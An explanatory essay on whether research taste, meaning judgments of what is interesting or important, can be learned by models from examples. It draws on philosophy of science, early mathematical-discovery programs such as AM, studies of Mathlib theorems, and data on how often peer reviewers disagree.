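# Can judgments of what is interesting or important be learned from examples?

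## What does it mean to learn importance from examples?

Journal editors, peer reviewers, funders and heads of laboratories decide which ideas deserve attention. Few follow a written rule, and most learned the job by watching earlier decisions. Developers can try the same method with machine learning by collecting past cases with their verdicts and training a model to predict the verdict on new ones. Such a model is a learned judge, and each past case with its verdict is an exemplar. The skill is often called research taste. Robertson's *Research Taste*, a short reference entry for people who work on AI alignment, defines it as "the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry". Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and to check that they do. If machines can acquire research taste, they might one day choose which alignment research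 to pursue.

Suppose an editor at a management journal has sorted several thousand papers into four piles, from exceptional down to limited, and colleagues trust the sorting. When they ask for the rule, the editor says that the best papers address a real question, but concedes that many papers in the bottom pile do too. Now suppose a model receives only the text of each paper and the name of its pile, without criteria or reviews.

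Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, turned published management articles into short pitches that kept the research question and theoretical framing but left out the methods, results, authors and journal. They labeled each pitch with the prestige tier of the journal that had published the article. After training on 4,479 pitches, their best single model put 59.2% of 120 new ones in the right tier, compared with 25% for guessing. The model clearly learned something, but the tier is a fact about the journal, and how it relates to importance needs explaining.

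### Interesting, novel, important, influential

People use "interesting", "novel", "important" and "influential" almost interchangeably when describing research, but a judge that predicts one of these qualities may be useless for predicting the others. A result is interesting when it holds the attention of some audience, so it can interest one audience and not another. It is novel when it differs from what the field already had. It is important when, if true, it changes a good deal of what people can explain or do. It is influential when other people take it up, which is a historical fact that anyone can check by counting.

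In *The Republic of Science*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) made several of these distinctions. He divided a paper's scientific value into its accuracy, its systematic importance, and the intrinsic interest of its subject. He thought physics makes up for the dullness of inanimate things with its accuracy and theoretical scope, while biology makes up for having less of both with the interest of living things. Originality was a further criterion, which he measured by how much a discovery should surprise scientists. He considered the discovery of Neptune daring and ingenious, but of no great systematic importance.

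Polanyi also required plausibility, and his example shows that a report can have some of these qualities without the others. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh reported that hydrogen atoms striking a metal wire passed on energies of up to a hundred electron volts. If true, Polanyi wrote, this would have been far more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. Physicists could find no fault with the experiment, but they did not believe the result and ignored it, apparently without missing anything. The report was novel and would have been important if true, but it had almost no influence. Conversely, a paper describing a convenient piece of software may collect thousands of citations without changing what anybody thinks about the world.

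Archives mostly hold records of influence, or of decisions such as acceptance. A recorded outcome that stands in for importance is a proxy label. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) use citations as the proxy in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They define a paper's potential impact as its total expected citations over all future years, and they train on pairs of papers from the same field and period, labelled by which has more citations. Gong and colleagues object that citations take years to build up, depend on the venue's prestige and the authors' networks, and are not visible to a reviewer when deciding. Journal tier is closer to that decision, but an editor's decision is not the same as importance, so journal tier is still a proxy, as they accept.

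### Why examples might teach what rules cannot

The usual reason for expecting examples to succeed where rules fail is that people know many things they cannot put into words. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to say how. Medical students memorise lists of symptoms but cannot use them until they have practised with patients. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, called this tacit knowledge and found experimental support for it in work by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary. They briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects soon anticipated the shock when one of those syllables appeared, but when asked which syllables led to shocks, they picked the wrong ones. Learning from the sorted piles is nearly the same, with the editor's verdict in place of the shock.

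Polanyi accepted that tacit knowledge can be partly put into words. Studies of movement can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, and knowing them may help in training. But he thought such an analysis is always incomplete, because the learner must still discover how to put the pieces together. Teaching by example is also incomplete, because a teacher who points at instances relies on the pupil to discover what they have in common, which the teacher could not tell him.

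Thomas Kuhn found the same thing in the training of scientists, and he discusses it most fully in the 1969 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. Physics students often report that they have read a chapter and understood it perfectly but cannot do the problems at the end. The difficulty usually goes away when they see a new problem as like one they have already met. Newton's second law, f = ma, takes one form for a falling stone, another for a pendulum, and a pair of linked equations for two interacting oscillators. Students learn to see all of these as the same kind of situation by doing problems. Kuhn called the solved problems that teach this "exemplars", and he insisted that the learner groups them without ever answering the question "Similar with respect to what?"

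Critics took this for an appeal to private intuition. Kuhn replied that the intuitions are shared by a group, which has tested them and passes them on through training, and that they can be analyzed. He was experimenting with a computer program to study them at an elementary level.

Recognising which problems matter is a further step beyond recognising a kind of problem, and Kuhn gives less reason to think that examples can teach it. He thought that scientists share values such as accuracy, simplicity and fruitfulness but apply them differently. Einstein, for example, found an inconsistency in the old quantum theory intolerable, while Bohr expected ordinary work to resolve it. Kuhn suspected that this variety is useful, because a field would cease to function if everyone embraced each new theory, and would have few or no revolutions if nobody did. A judge that learns from pooled verdicts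 is likely to learn the majority's weighting of these values and lose the variety. The examples it learns from can also go out of date. Kuhn argued that some things move from one group to another during a scientific revolution, as metals did when chemists reclassified them from compounds to elements.

If qualified people disagree, someone has to decide whose verdicts to use as examples. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), David Hume proposed the joint verdict of good critics, people with strong sense and delicate perception who are practised, have compared many works, and have rid themselves of prejudice. He explained delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a large cask and call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everybody laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. Hume commented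 that their taste would have been just as good if nobody had emptied the cask, but harder to prove. In research, the equivalent of the key might be a replication or a practical use, which can take decades to appear.

Tong and colleagues cite Hume when they treat citations as the verdict of a scientific community, but his essay only weakly supports this. Hume thought good critics were rare, whereas a citation count includes everyone who publishes, prejudiced or not. He also warned that authority or prejudice can make a bad poet popular for a time, and he relied on admiration that lasts across centuries and countries to expose such cases. Citations from the first few years after publication don't show lasting admiration. Hume even thought scientific work was less likely than poetry to keep its reputation, since philosophical systems come and go with fashion while Virgil keeps his readers.

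Hume also accepted that people can disagree without anyone being at fault. For example, a reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty. Where reviewers differ in this way, even a perfect judge could not predict every verdict.

### Many rules fit the same examples

The gap that Polanyi left for the pupil to bridge is also a problem in logic. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for anything that is green if people first examine it before some future date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the two descriptions fit the evidence equally well, but they predict different colors for an emerald first examined after that date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) concludes that to learn from past cases, we must already distinguish descriptions that carry over to new cases from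 those that do not. Goodman proposed that "green" is the better choice because people have a longer record of using it to make successful predictions.

The editor's piles have the same defect. The top pile might hold papers that settle an old dispute, or it might hold papers with large datasets, if those happen to be the same papers. One top paper with a small dataset would eliminate the dataset rule. But more papers like those in the piles could not eliminate the rule "settles an old dispute if submitted before 2030, and has a short title if submitted later", because they all arrived before 2030.

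If the editor also gave the model a rule, the rule could itself be read in more than one way. Ludwig Wittgenstein illustrated this problem in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) with a pupil who copies print into handwriting, using a table that pairs each printed letter with a written one. If the pupil always writes the letter one row further down, he is still using the table, only differently. He could also shift by one more row each time a letter comes up. Wittgenstein asked where the line runs between this and copying at random, but did not draw one. In section 201, he stated the general paradox that any course of action can be made to agree with a rule, given a suitable reading of it. A written criterion such as "asks a real question" therefore needs examples to fix its meaning, just as the examples needed a rule.

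In practice, people do learn from examples and usually converge. They share senses, a language and a training, so they never consider most of the rules that fit. A language model also starts with strong leanings, from pretraining on an enormous body of text, and these make the short-title rule an unlikely guess. But its leanings may not match the editor's. The model may settle on a surface feature such as polished prose, which correlates with the editor's verdict but doesn't make a paper important.

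### How a machine learns from sorted cases

In supervised learning, a program gives a model an item, compares the model's predicted label with the correct one, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. It repeats this over thousands of items. Fine-tuning applies this procedure to an existing model, such as a general-purpose language model, using a specific set of examples. Gong and colleagues fine-tuned their model on pitches that each ended in the name of a tier, and counted only errors in the tier name, so the model was trained only to predict the tier from the pitch's content.

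A lighter method leaves the model's internal numbers unchanged. A user pastes a few sorted papers into the prompt, which is the text the model receives as input, and asks the model to sort the next one.

With either method, the test has to use held-out items, cases the developers kept away from the model. Otherwise a good score might reflect memory. Gong and colleagues excluded their test pitches from fine-tuning and drew them only from articles published after 30 June 2025. Held-out testing does little to detect a wrong rule that works on both the training and test items, and many wrong rules will work on both when the items come from the same journals and years.

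Some judges learn from pairs instead of piles, since it is often easier to say which of two papers is better than to grade one alone. The standard way to turn such comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item i a score s_i and sets the probability that i beats j at

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + exp(s_j − s_i)).

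If paper A has a score of 2 and paper B a score of 1, A beats B with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of three points gives about 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so 102 and 101 would also give 0.73.

To train a judge of this kind, developers have a model compute each paper's score from its text, then penalise the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual winner. The penalty is about 0.31 if A won and about 1.31 if B won, in which case training lowers A's score relative to B's. The scores are whatever numbers best reproduce the recorded verdicts, and nothing in the formula requires them to measure quality. Because each paper gets a single number, the scores also cannot represent an editor who prefers A to B for its novelty, B to C for its accuracy, and C to A for its subject.

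Tong and colleagues don't use explicit scores. They train a model to read the titles and abstracts of two papers, write out its reasoning and pick one, and they reward it when its choice matches the citation record. They then use it as a reward model, which means its judgments are used to train another model, in this case one that proposes research ideas.

### Label, standard and value

A judge that does well on held-out items could have learned any of three things. It may have learned to predict the recorded labels, including the accidents that affected them. It may have learned the community's standard, which the labels reflect imperfectly. For example, a journal may once have accepted a weak paper because its author was famous, even though the paper fell short of the editors' own standard. Or the judge may have learned to recognise the real value of the work, which a whole community can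 misjudge. Polanyi defended the authority of scientific opinion but conceded that it sometimes discourages or suppresses original work for a time.

A model trained on thousands of editors' decisions can in principle average out the chance factors in each one, and so apply the field's standard more consistently than any single editor. But averaging doesn't remove a mistake that the whole field shares.

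Tong and colleagues prompt their judge to say which of two papers has more citations. In an example they print, its reasoning covers the publication dates, the topic and "citation momentum", and it picks the right paper partly on the ground that optimisation algorithms stay useful longer than methods for generating training data. How long a method stays useful has some bearing on a paper's value, while citation momentum is about citations.

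A hypothetical example shows how much a label such as citation count can differ from value. Suppose there are 1,000 held-out pairs, each with one paper on a fashionable topic and one on an unfashionable topic. The fashionable paper has more citations in 800 pairs, but fashion is unrelated to value, so it is more valuable in only 500. A judge that always picks the fashionable paper is therefore 80% accurate at predicting which paper has more citations and 50% accurate at predicting which is more valuable, no better than chance. Testing it on another 10,000 pairs from the same years would give the same 80%. To detect the problem, an evaluator would need pairs whose value is known from another source, such as replication or long use, and would have to check those in which the unfashionable paper was better.

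## Can interestingness be written down as a rule instead?

A judge trained on citations may end up following a rule about fashion that nobody chose. If researchers could say what makes an idea interesting, developers could program that rule directly, and anyone could read it and dispute it. People who build programs for mathematical discovery have tried this since the 1970s. Such a program can combine concepts endlessly, and most of the combinations are worthless, so it needs a way to decide what to work on next. Mathematics is also a fairly easy field to try this in, because its objects are exact and there is no experimental error.

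### AM and its heuristics

The best-known attempt is AM, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote for his doctorate in 1976. *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery* (Colton, Bundy and Walsh, 2000) describes it in a survey of five discovery programs. AM started with 115 elementary concepts, such as sets, and kept a record for each, with 25 slots for its definition, examples, conjectures and so on. It also kept an agenda of up to 4,000 tasks, each of which was an operation on one slot of one concept, such as finding more examples. AM took the top task, searched its 242 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for those that applied, and carried them out. The heuristics could fill the slot, create a new concept or add tasks to the agenda. One way to create a concept was to make the two inputs of a function equal, which turns multiplication into squaring.

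A heuristic that added a task also supplied reasons for doing it, each with a numerical strength. AM ranked tasks on its agenda by combining the number of reasons with a weighted sum of their strengths. Reasons to care about the concept counted more than reasons to care about the slot or the action. AM had a dozen heuristics for judging whether any concept was interesting. For example, a concept is interesting if it appears in interesting conjectures, if it can be derived in more than one way, or if all its examples share some rare property. It is dull if several attempts to find examples turn up few.

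AM started from sets and used these rules to reach prime numbers and highly composite numbers. A highly composite number has more divisors than any smaller number; 12, for example, has six. AM also conjectured, but did not prove, that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way (the fundamental theorem of arithmetic) and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (Goldbach's conjecture).

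It is less clear that AM's discoveries came from its rules of interest. A session could produce only about 170 new concepts, and the user could interrupt at any time and name a concept to mark it as interesting. Of AM's 43 heuristics for judging a concept's interest, 33 passed on interest from somewhere else, so a single hint could have a large effect. If Lenat showed an interest in division, AM became much more likely to find the function that counts a number's divisors, and then the primes, which have exactly two. Lenat wrote that AM's best examples "were brought to full fruition only by a human developer".

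In *AM: a case study in AI methodology*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) criticised AM on other grounds, as an example of a large, impressive program whose obscure techniques made it a poor base for further research. This obscurity matters because AM's discoveries support the published heuristics only if those heuristics produced them.

Lenat came to doubt the original story too. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown explain that AM stored each concept as a short piece of code in the programming language Lisp and made new concepts by altering that code. Lisp is so close to mathematics that a small change to a useful definition often gives another useful definition. On this account, AM did well largely because the candidates it generated were good, which made choosing among them easy. It stalled because it could not find new heuristics for the fields it had opened up. The rules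 Lenat wrote for sets gave little guidance about which facts about prime numbers were worth having.

The obvious remedy was a program that could also learn heuristics, and Lenat's *EURISKO* presented one of the same name. Learning heuristics turned out to be much harder than he had expected. Small changes to the code of a good heuristic nearly always produced a useless one, because heuristics are not closely related to Lisp. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, remarked that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had followed AM in the decade since it appeared.

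### Six grounds for interest

Colton and colleagues compared AM with four later programs. GT and Graffiti worked mainly on graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. A program by Rajiv Bagai and colleagues worked on plane geometry, and HR, which Colton and colleagues built, started with algebraic structures called groups. Colton and colleagues identified six criteria that these programs used to rate concepts or conjectures.

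| Ground | How one program applies it |
|---|---|
| Plausibility | Graffiti drops a conjecture if any graph in its database contradicts it |
| Novelty | Graffiti keeps a new bound on a quantity only if it is tighter than every earlier bound for at least one graph |
| Surprise | HR takes two definitions that appear equivalent and measures how little their constructions have in common |
| Applicability | GT drops a new concept if it can generate only a few graphs that fit |
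| Comprehensibility | HR gives a lower score to a concept that builds on many earlier ones |
| Utility | HR measures how closely a concept sorts groups into categories that the user supplied |

All six are sensible, but they don't add up to a rule, because the same measurement can count for or against a concept. For example, 2 is the only even prime number. One program might rate the concept of even primes as interesting because it leads to the conjecture that there are no others, while another might rate it as dull because it has a single example. GT threw away concepts with few examples, while one of HR's measures favours concepts that apply to few things. HR adds its measures together using weights set by the user, so somebody with taste still has to decide how to weigh novelty against simplicity, just as Kuhn's scientists share values but apply them differently.

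Graffiti had the most success with mathematicians, and more than 60 papers investigated its conjectures. It proposes inequalities between quantities that are often hard to compute, so almost any true and tight bound is useful to somebody. The rule works in graph theory because graph theorists had already decided which quantities they cared about. HR had no such list to work from in number theory. It found 14 sequences of whole numbers that were missing from the standard encyclopedia, and some neat facts about them. One is that if the sum of a number's divisors is prime, then so is the count of its divisors. (The divisors of 9 are 1, 3 and 9, which sum to 13, and there are three of them.) These results pass the tests of novelty and surprise, but they aren't necessarily important.

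Another difficulty is that a program has to rate a concept as soon as it appears, while the concept's real interest may only emerge much later. Colton and colleagues suggest that Fermat's Last Theorem could have ended up in the appendix of a textbook if it had been easy to prove.

### Interest as progress in compression

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber offers one principle in place of a list. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, argues that data are interesting to an observer for as long as the observer is getting better at compressing them, that is, at describing them in fewer bits without losing anything. He defines interest as the first derivative of compressibility, or the steepness of the learning curve. If C_t(D) is the number of bits the observer needs at step t to describe the data D, then in discrete steps the interest of D is

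I_t(D) = C_{t−1}(D) − C_t(D).

Suppose the data are 1,000 binary digits, made up of a ten-digit block repeated 100 times. An observer who hasn't noticed the repetition needs 1,000 bits to describe them. Once she notices it, she needs ten bits for the block and perhaps 30 for the instruction to repeat it, so the interest at that step is 1,000 − 40 = 960. At the next step she still needs 40 bits, so the interest is zero. A slower observer who takes four steps to work out the pattern averages 240 per step. The interest is zero throughout for the record of 1,000 coin tosses, because there is no pattern to find.

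The formula explains why unpredictable noise and the familiar multiplication table both bore a mathematician. A simple measure of surprise would give noise, such as a series of coin tosses, a high score. Schmidhuber also applies the principle to infants, artists and comedians, and it has many strengths as an account of curiosity.

The formula has serious problems as a rule for choosing research. It gives a score only after the observer has learned something, while a funder has to choose between projects that nobody has carried out. The funder would have to forecast the progress, which is the judgment the formula was supposed to replace. The score also depends on the observer. A child learning arithmetic may progress faster than anyone at a research institute, and a field has no single compressor whose progress everyone could agree to measure.

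The number of bits a discovery saves is also a poor measure of its importance. Noticing that half of an enormous server log duplicates the other half would save billions of bits, far more than a one-line theorem seems to. A defender of this measure could reply that the theorem should get credit for everything it will eventually help people describe more briefly. This may be right, but then nobody can calculate the theorem's score without knowing what it will lead to.

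### Borrowing the judgment, or searching for it

Suppose an agent that chooses its own practice tasks has learned to carry a red block across a room. It can still improve at carrying a blue one, then a green one, so a rule that rewards learning will keep it practicing with blocks. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, proposed choosing tasks that are both learnable and interesting, with a language model judging which are interesting. They reasoned that a model trained on vast amounts of human writing has already learned what people find worth doing, so they didn't try to define "interesting" themselves.

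A sequel, *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), writes the agent's tasks as computer code. It uses one model to generate a task, retrieves the most similar tasks from an archive, and asks a model whether the new task is interesting compared with them. The procedure is based on how a researcher checks the literature before publishing. The prompt explains "interesting" with words such as novel, surprising, diverse and worthwhile, which are close to the grounds in the table above. Nobody has to turn these words into numbers, because the model learned what they mean from its training text. The method therefore still depends on learning from examples, although nobody selected the examples or recorded verdicts on them.

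In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) used a machine to find explicit measures of interestingness instead of writing them by hand. They built an environment called Fermat, in which a program defines concepts and proves theorems through a fixed set of symbolic actions. Their method, EvoAbstract, uses a language model to propose measures and an evolutionary search to improve them. They report that the resulting measures guided discovery significantly better than hard-coded ones in elementary number theory and in finite fields, which are number systems with finitely many elements.

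A machine can write better rules of this kind than Lenat's successors wrote by hand. But Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, points out that the search evaluates a measure only by the concepts it produces, and that agents like OMNI use a model's judgments without checking them against what people select.

### Checking the rules against mathematicians' choices

Gangloff made that check on Mathlib, a large shared library of theorems written for Lean, a program that verifies proofs by computer. Mathlib's contributors single out certain theorems by listing them as the main results of a file, including them in curated lists such as "100 theorems", or giving them a name. Gangloff described each theorem by 15 features of its statement and proof, and fitted a weight to each feature so that the weighted sum would predict these choices. He then compared pairs of theorems from the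 same subfield, one singled out and one not, and measured how often the singled-out theorem had the higher weighted sum.

| Predictor | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length relative to statement length | 69% | 67% | 69% |
| Depth of the chain of earlier results | 73% | 72% | 71% |
| All features together | 78% | 83% | 83% |
| Language model shown the statement | 76% | 81% | 77% |
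| Features and language model combined | 81% | 87% | 84% |

The fitted weights support some of the old intuitions about what makes a theorem interesting. HR used the length of a proof as a sign that a theorem was worth having, and the weights do favour theorems with long proofs and short statements. The evidence for surprise is weaker. The mathematician John Conway said a good conjecture "should be outrageous", but the weights count against statements to which a general language model assigns low probability. This is an imperfect test of Conway's view, because an outrageous claim can be made in ordinary words. Any single feature does much worse than the combination.

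The weights are also widely shared. One common set keeps between 91% and 99% of the predictive signal for each of the three kinds of choice, and giving algebra, probability and the other subfields their own weights doesn't improve the predictions. Gangloff studied about 20,000 papers and found that individual authors have stable preferences, but these are small compared with what everyone shares. A written rule therefore looks more feasible than the experience with AM suggested. But the weights come from thousands of past choices, so the trade-offs between grounds for interest were learned from examples, whereas the earlier programs left them to their users.

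The language model in the table is Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, so the comparison probably understates what current models can do. It wasn't trained on the choices it was predicting. When Gangloff also gave it the proofs, it matched the features on main results and named theorems and beat them on curated lists, apparently because it had learned which theorems people teach and survey. On ordinary papers, where most of the dependencies between results are implicit, features of the statement reached 53%, barely above chance, and the model reached 67%. Memorization of the papers doesn't explain this, since both methods did better on papers posted after the models' release.

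The method fails at two tasks that matter for discovery, telling well-known theorems from dull variants and picking out main definitions. Gangloff had a language model write the variants, such as special cases and weaker versions. Without clues from the surrounding text, the features put the real theorem first in 33% of groups, against 21% for guessing, and the gain disappeared on kinds of variant missing from the training data. For definitions, the features available in advance reached only 61% and the language model 55%, while later use reached 68%. Mathematicians seem to value a theorem for what it contains, but a definition for what it lets them do, which they can't see until they have used it. The weak evidence for a rule about definitions is a particular problem for AM, HR and Fermat, because much of their work is inventing concepts.

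A model's agreement with people about existing problems may also be a poor guide to its agreement with them about new ones. *A Matter of Interest* (2025) compared people's ratings of mathematics problems with those of models including GPT-5, o3 and DeepSeek R1. The models that agreed best with people about human-written problems did not reliably agree best about problems written by a language model. A developer who chooses a model by testing it on textbook problems could therefore choose the wrong one for sorting problems written by a language model.

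### What solving a problem is for

The sorting is becoming a larger part of the work, because AI now proves major results. In 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and Anthropic's model Claude, working largely on its own, took eleven days to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) recount in *After Math* that on 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

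Three days later, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists declared in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) that AI companies were harming the field by treating its problems as a benchmark. They called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy because it required new ideas, which others then simplified and taught until they reached textbooks. Companies can now announce solutions faster than anyone can simplify and teach the ideas behind them, so a solved problem is weaker evidence that people have understood something.

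Cohn argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) that even people who only want answers need understanding, because without it they can't work out which question to ask. He finds current models much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions, and he considers an impenetrable solution barely progress at all. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, takes the opposite view in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He writes that mathematicians have always relied on theorems they haven't fully digested, and that a flood of machine proofs may usefully force them to decide what is worth understanding.

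If understanding is the goal, a measure computed from a theorem and its proof can capture only part of it, because the rest depends on what people later do with the result. Mathematicians also disagree about the goal. *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) describes a spectrum from those who seek understanding in order to solve problems to those who solve problems in order to understand. Gowers thinks having people all along this spectrum has been good for mathematics, and he declined to sign partly because the letter seemed to treat one end as correct. Fixing the weights in a rule would mean choosing one point on the spectrum for everyone.

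Learning the weights from past decisions doesn't avoid the problem. In a reply published in Proofs and Prompts alongside Nguyen's, M. Levent Doğan agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but objects that its institutions have always rewarded output. Hiring committees go by publication lists, and departments count papers and citations. A judge trained on past decisions would take its examples from these records.

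## Do reviewers agree enough for their verdicts to be predicted?

Publication lists depend on reviewers' verdicts, which are useful as examples only if they reflect something about the paper. If a second group of reviewers would have reversed a decision, a model can learn little from it. The organizers of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, have twice measured how often two groups of reviewers reach different decisions on the same paper.

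### Two committees for the same papers

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) describe the first experiment, which they ran as program chairs in 2014. They randomly picked about 170 of the 1,678 submissions and sent each one to two independent committees. The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 25.9%. Most of the agreement was about what to reject. The first committee accepted 43 papers, and the second accepted only 22 of those, so a rerun with new reviewers would have changed about half of the conference program. Because the sample of accepted papers is small, the share that would survive a rerun could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to a little over 60%.

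The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale, without telling the reviewers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. Committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35.1%. Again, one committee rejected about half (50.6%) of the papers that the other accepted. If papers that the chairs had marked as borderline count as agreements, the disagreement rate falls to 16%. But for 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions.

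The committees agreed least about the best papers. One recommended 29 papers for a talk or other special attention and the other recommended 25, but only three papers were on both lists. That is 8% less disagreement than random choice would produce, compared with 35% less for ordinary acceptance. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* found a similar pattern in grant review, where pairs of reviewers agreed 81–82% of the time on whether poorer applications deserved funding, but only 33–35% of the time for the top ones. Part of that gap arises because reviewers who each favor few applications will rarely favor the same ones by chance. The NeurIPS comparison allows for this, and the gap remains. This makes it harder to learn research taste from reviewers, because taste is mostly needed for finding the best ideas.

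To find out where the disagreement came from, Cortes and Lawrence split each score into three parts:

y_ij = f_i + b_j + e_ij.

Here f_i is the quality that all reviewers see in paper i, b_j is how generous reviewer j usually is, and e_ij is reviewer j's personal opinion of paper i. With generosity removed, shared quality had a variance of 1.28 and personal opinion had a variance of 1.27, so about half of the remaining variation in scores was subjective.

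Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, made a similar estimate for ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, using 134,912 public reviews from 2017 to 2025. Paper quality accounted for 38–58% of the variation in scores, depending on the year. Huang then simulated pairs of committees, which disagreed on 20–25% of papers. The disagreement rate showed no robust trend, though submissions grew about 24-fold over the period. The simulation probably understates disagreement, because it gave a rate of 21.9% for NeurIPS 2021 papers that reached a decision, when the real rate was 26.6%.

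Careless reviewing probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement among reviewers. In a survey at NeurIPS 2021, co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed with each other about a third of the time.

### Review scores and later citations

Cortes and Lawrence also checked the 2014 scores against citations seven years later. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between a paper's score and the logarithm of its citation count was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. For the 680 rejected papers they traced, it was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones.

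This is weaker evidence against reviewers than it seems. The accepted papers were selected largely by score, so their scores varied less, which tends to lower any correlation. Citations are also a proxy label, and reviewers were scoring quality rather than predicting influence. But even when reviewers judged separately whether a paper might have a major impact, their answers had a correlation of only 0.16 with citations among accepted papers.

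The best predictor was the reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, and that other researchers cite clear papers more. If so, a model trained on these records could predict citations fairly well by learning to recognise clear writing.

### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is a misleading measure when most papers fail, because two committees that rejected everything would agree completely. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed share of agreements and p_e is the share expected from two independent committees with the same acceptance rates, then

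κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In 2014 the committees accepted 43 and 44 of the 166 papers, so by chance alone they would both have accepted 43 × 44/166, or about 11.4 papers on average.

| Outcome in 2014 | Observed papers | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 22 | 11.4 |
| Only one accepts | 43 | 64.2 |
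| Both reject | 101 | 90.4 |

The observed agreement is 123/166, or 0.741, and the expected agreement is 0.613, so kappa is (0.741 − 0.613)/(1 − 0.613), or 0.33. For the 2021 figures, kappa is just under 0.35.

Journal reviewers agree even less. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found a mean Cohen's kappa of 0.17. Studies with more manuscripts tended to report lower agreement, so the occasional high figure is somewhat suspect. Agreement is lower than at NeurIPS partly because the journal studies compare individual reviewers, while each NeurIPS verdict combines several reviewers and a chair.

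The benefit of combining reviewers follows a standard formula. Suppose that a share r of the variation in one reviewer's scores comes from real differences between the proposals. For the average of n reviewers, this share, called the reliability, rises to

nr/(1 + (n − 1)r).

In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) had 412 scientists review 48 grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health. They estimated that three reviewers, the usual number, give a reliability of 0.2 and twelve give 0.5. Both figures imply a correlation of about 0.08 between two reviewers' scores for the same proposals, so a single reviewer's score contains very little information about the proposal.

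The lowest agreement was also found among NIH reviewers. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) had 43 reviewers rate 25 applications and found no agreement. The outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposal. But all 25 applications had won funding, some after revision. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) showed that agreement often appears to be zero when a study includes only strong proposals, because they differ little in quality. In data from two agencies that covered every application, it found agreement above 0.6. The proposals in Forscher's study had all eventually won funding too, so the same caution applies.

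In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analyzed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found average reliabilities of 0.50–0.65. Hand-picked subject experts agreed slightly less than general panel members, although the researchers had predicted they would agree more. Together, the grant studies suggest that reviewers can tell strong proposals from weak ones fairly well but have great trouble ranking the strong ones.

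Discussion between reviewers can also make the labels look more reliable than they are. In *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, Carnes and Pier (2017) measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa. Alpha was 0.08 for individual reviewers and rose to 0.67 within panels after discussion, but it was −0.05 between panels. Discussion brought reviewers closer to the rest of their panel but no closer to what another panel would decide. ICLR's public scores also date from after discussion, so some of the apparent agreement about a paper's quality may come from its reviewers persuading each other.

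### How accurate can a judge appear?

If the labels are partly random, even a perfect judge will seem to make mistakes. Suppose that each paper has a correct verdict, that the recorded label is right with probability q, that the judge is right with probability a, and that their errors are independent. The judge matches the label when both are right, with probability aq, or when both are wrong, with probability (1 − a)(1 − q). The measured accuracy is therefore

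m = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q).

A perfect judge (a = 1) scores q, the noise ceiling. If 87% of the labels are right, a judge that is really 80% accurate scores 0.80 × 0.87 + 0.20 × 0.13, or about 72%.

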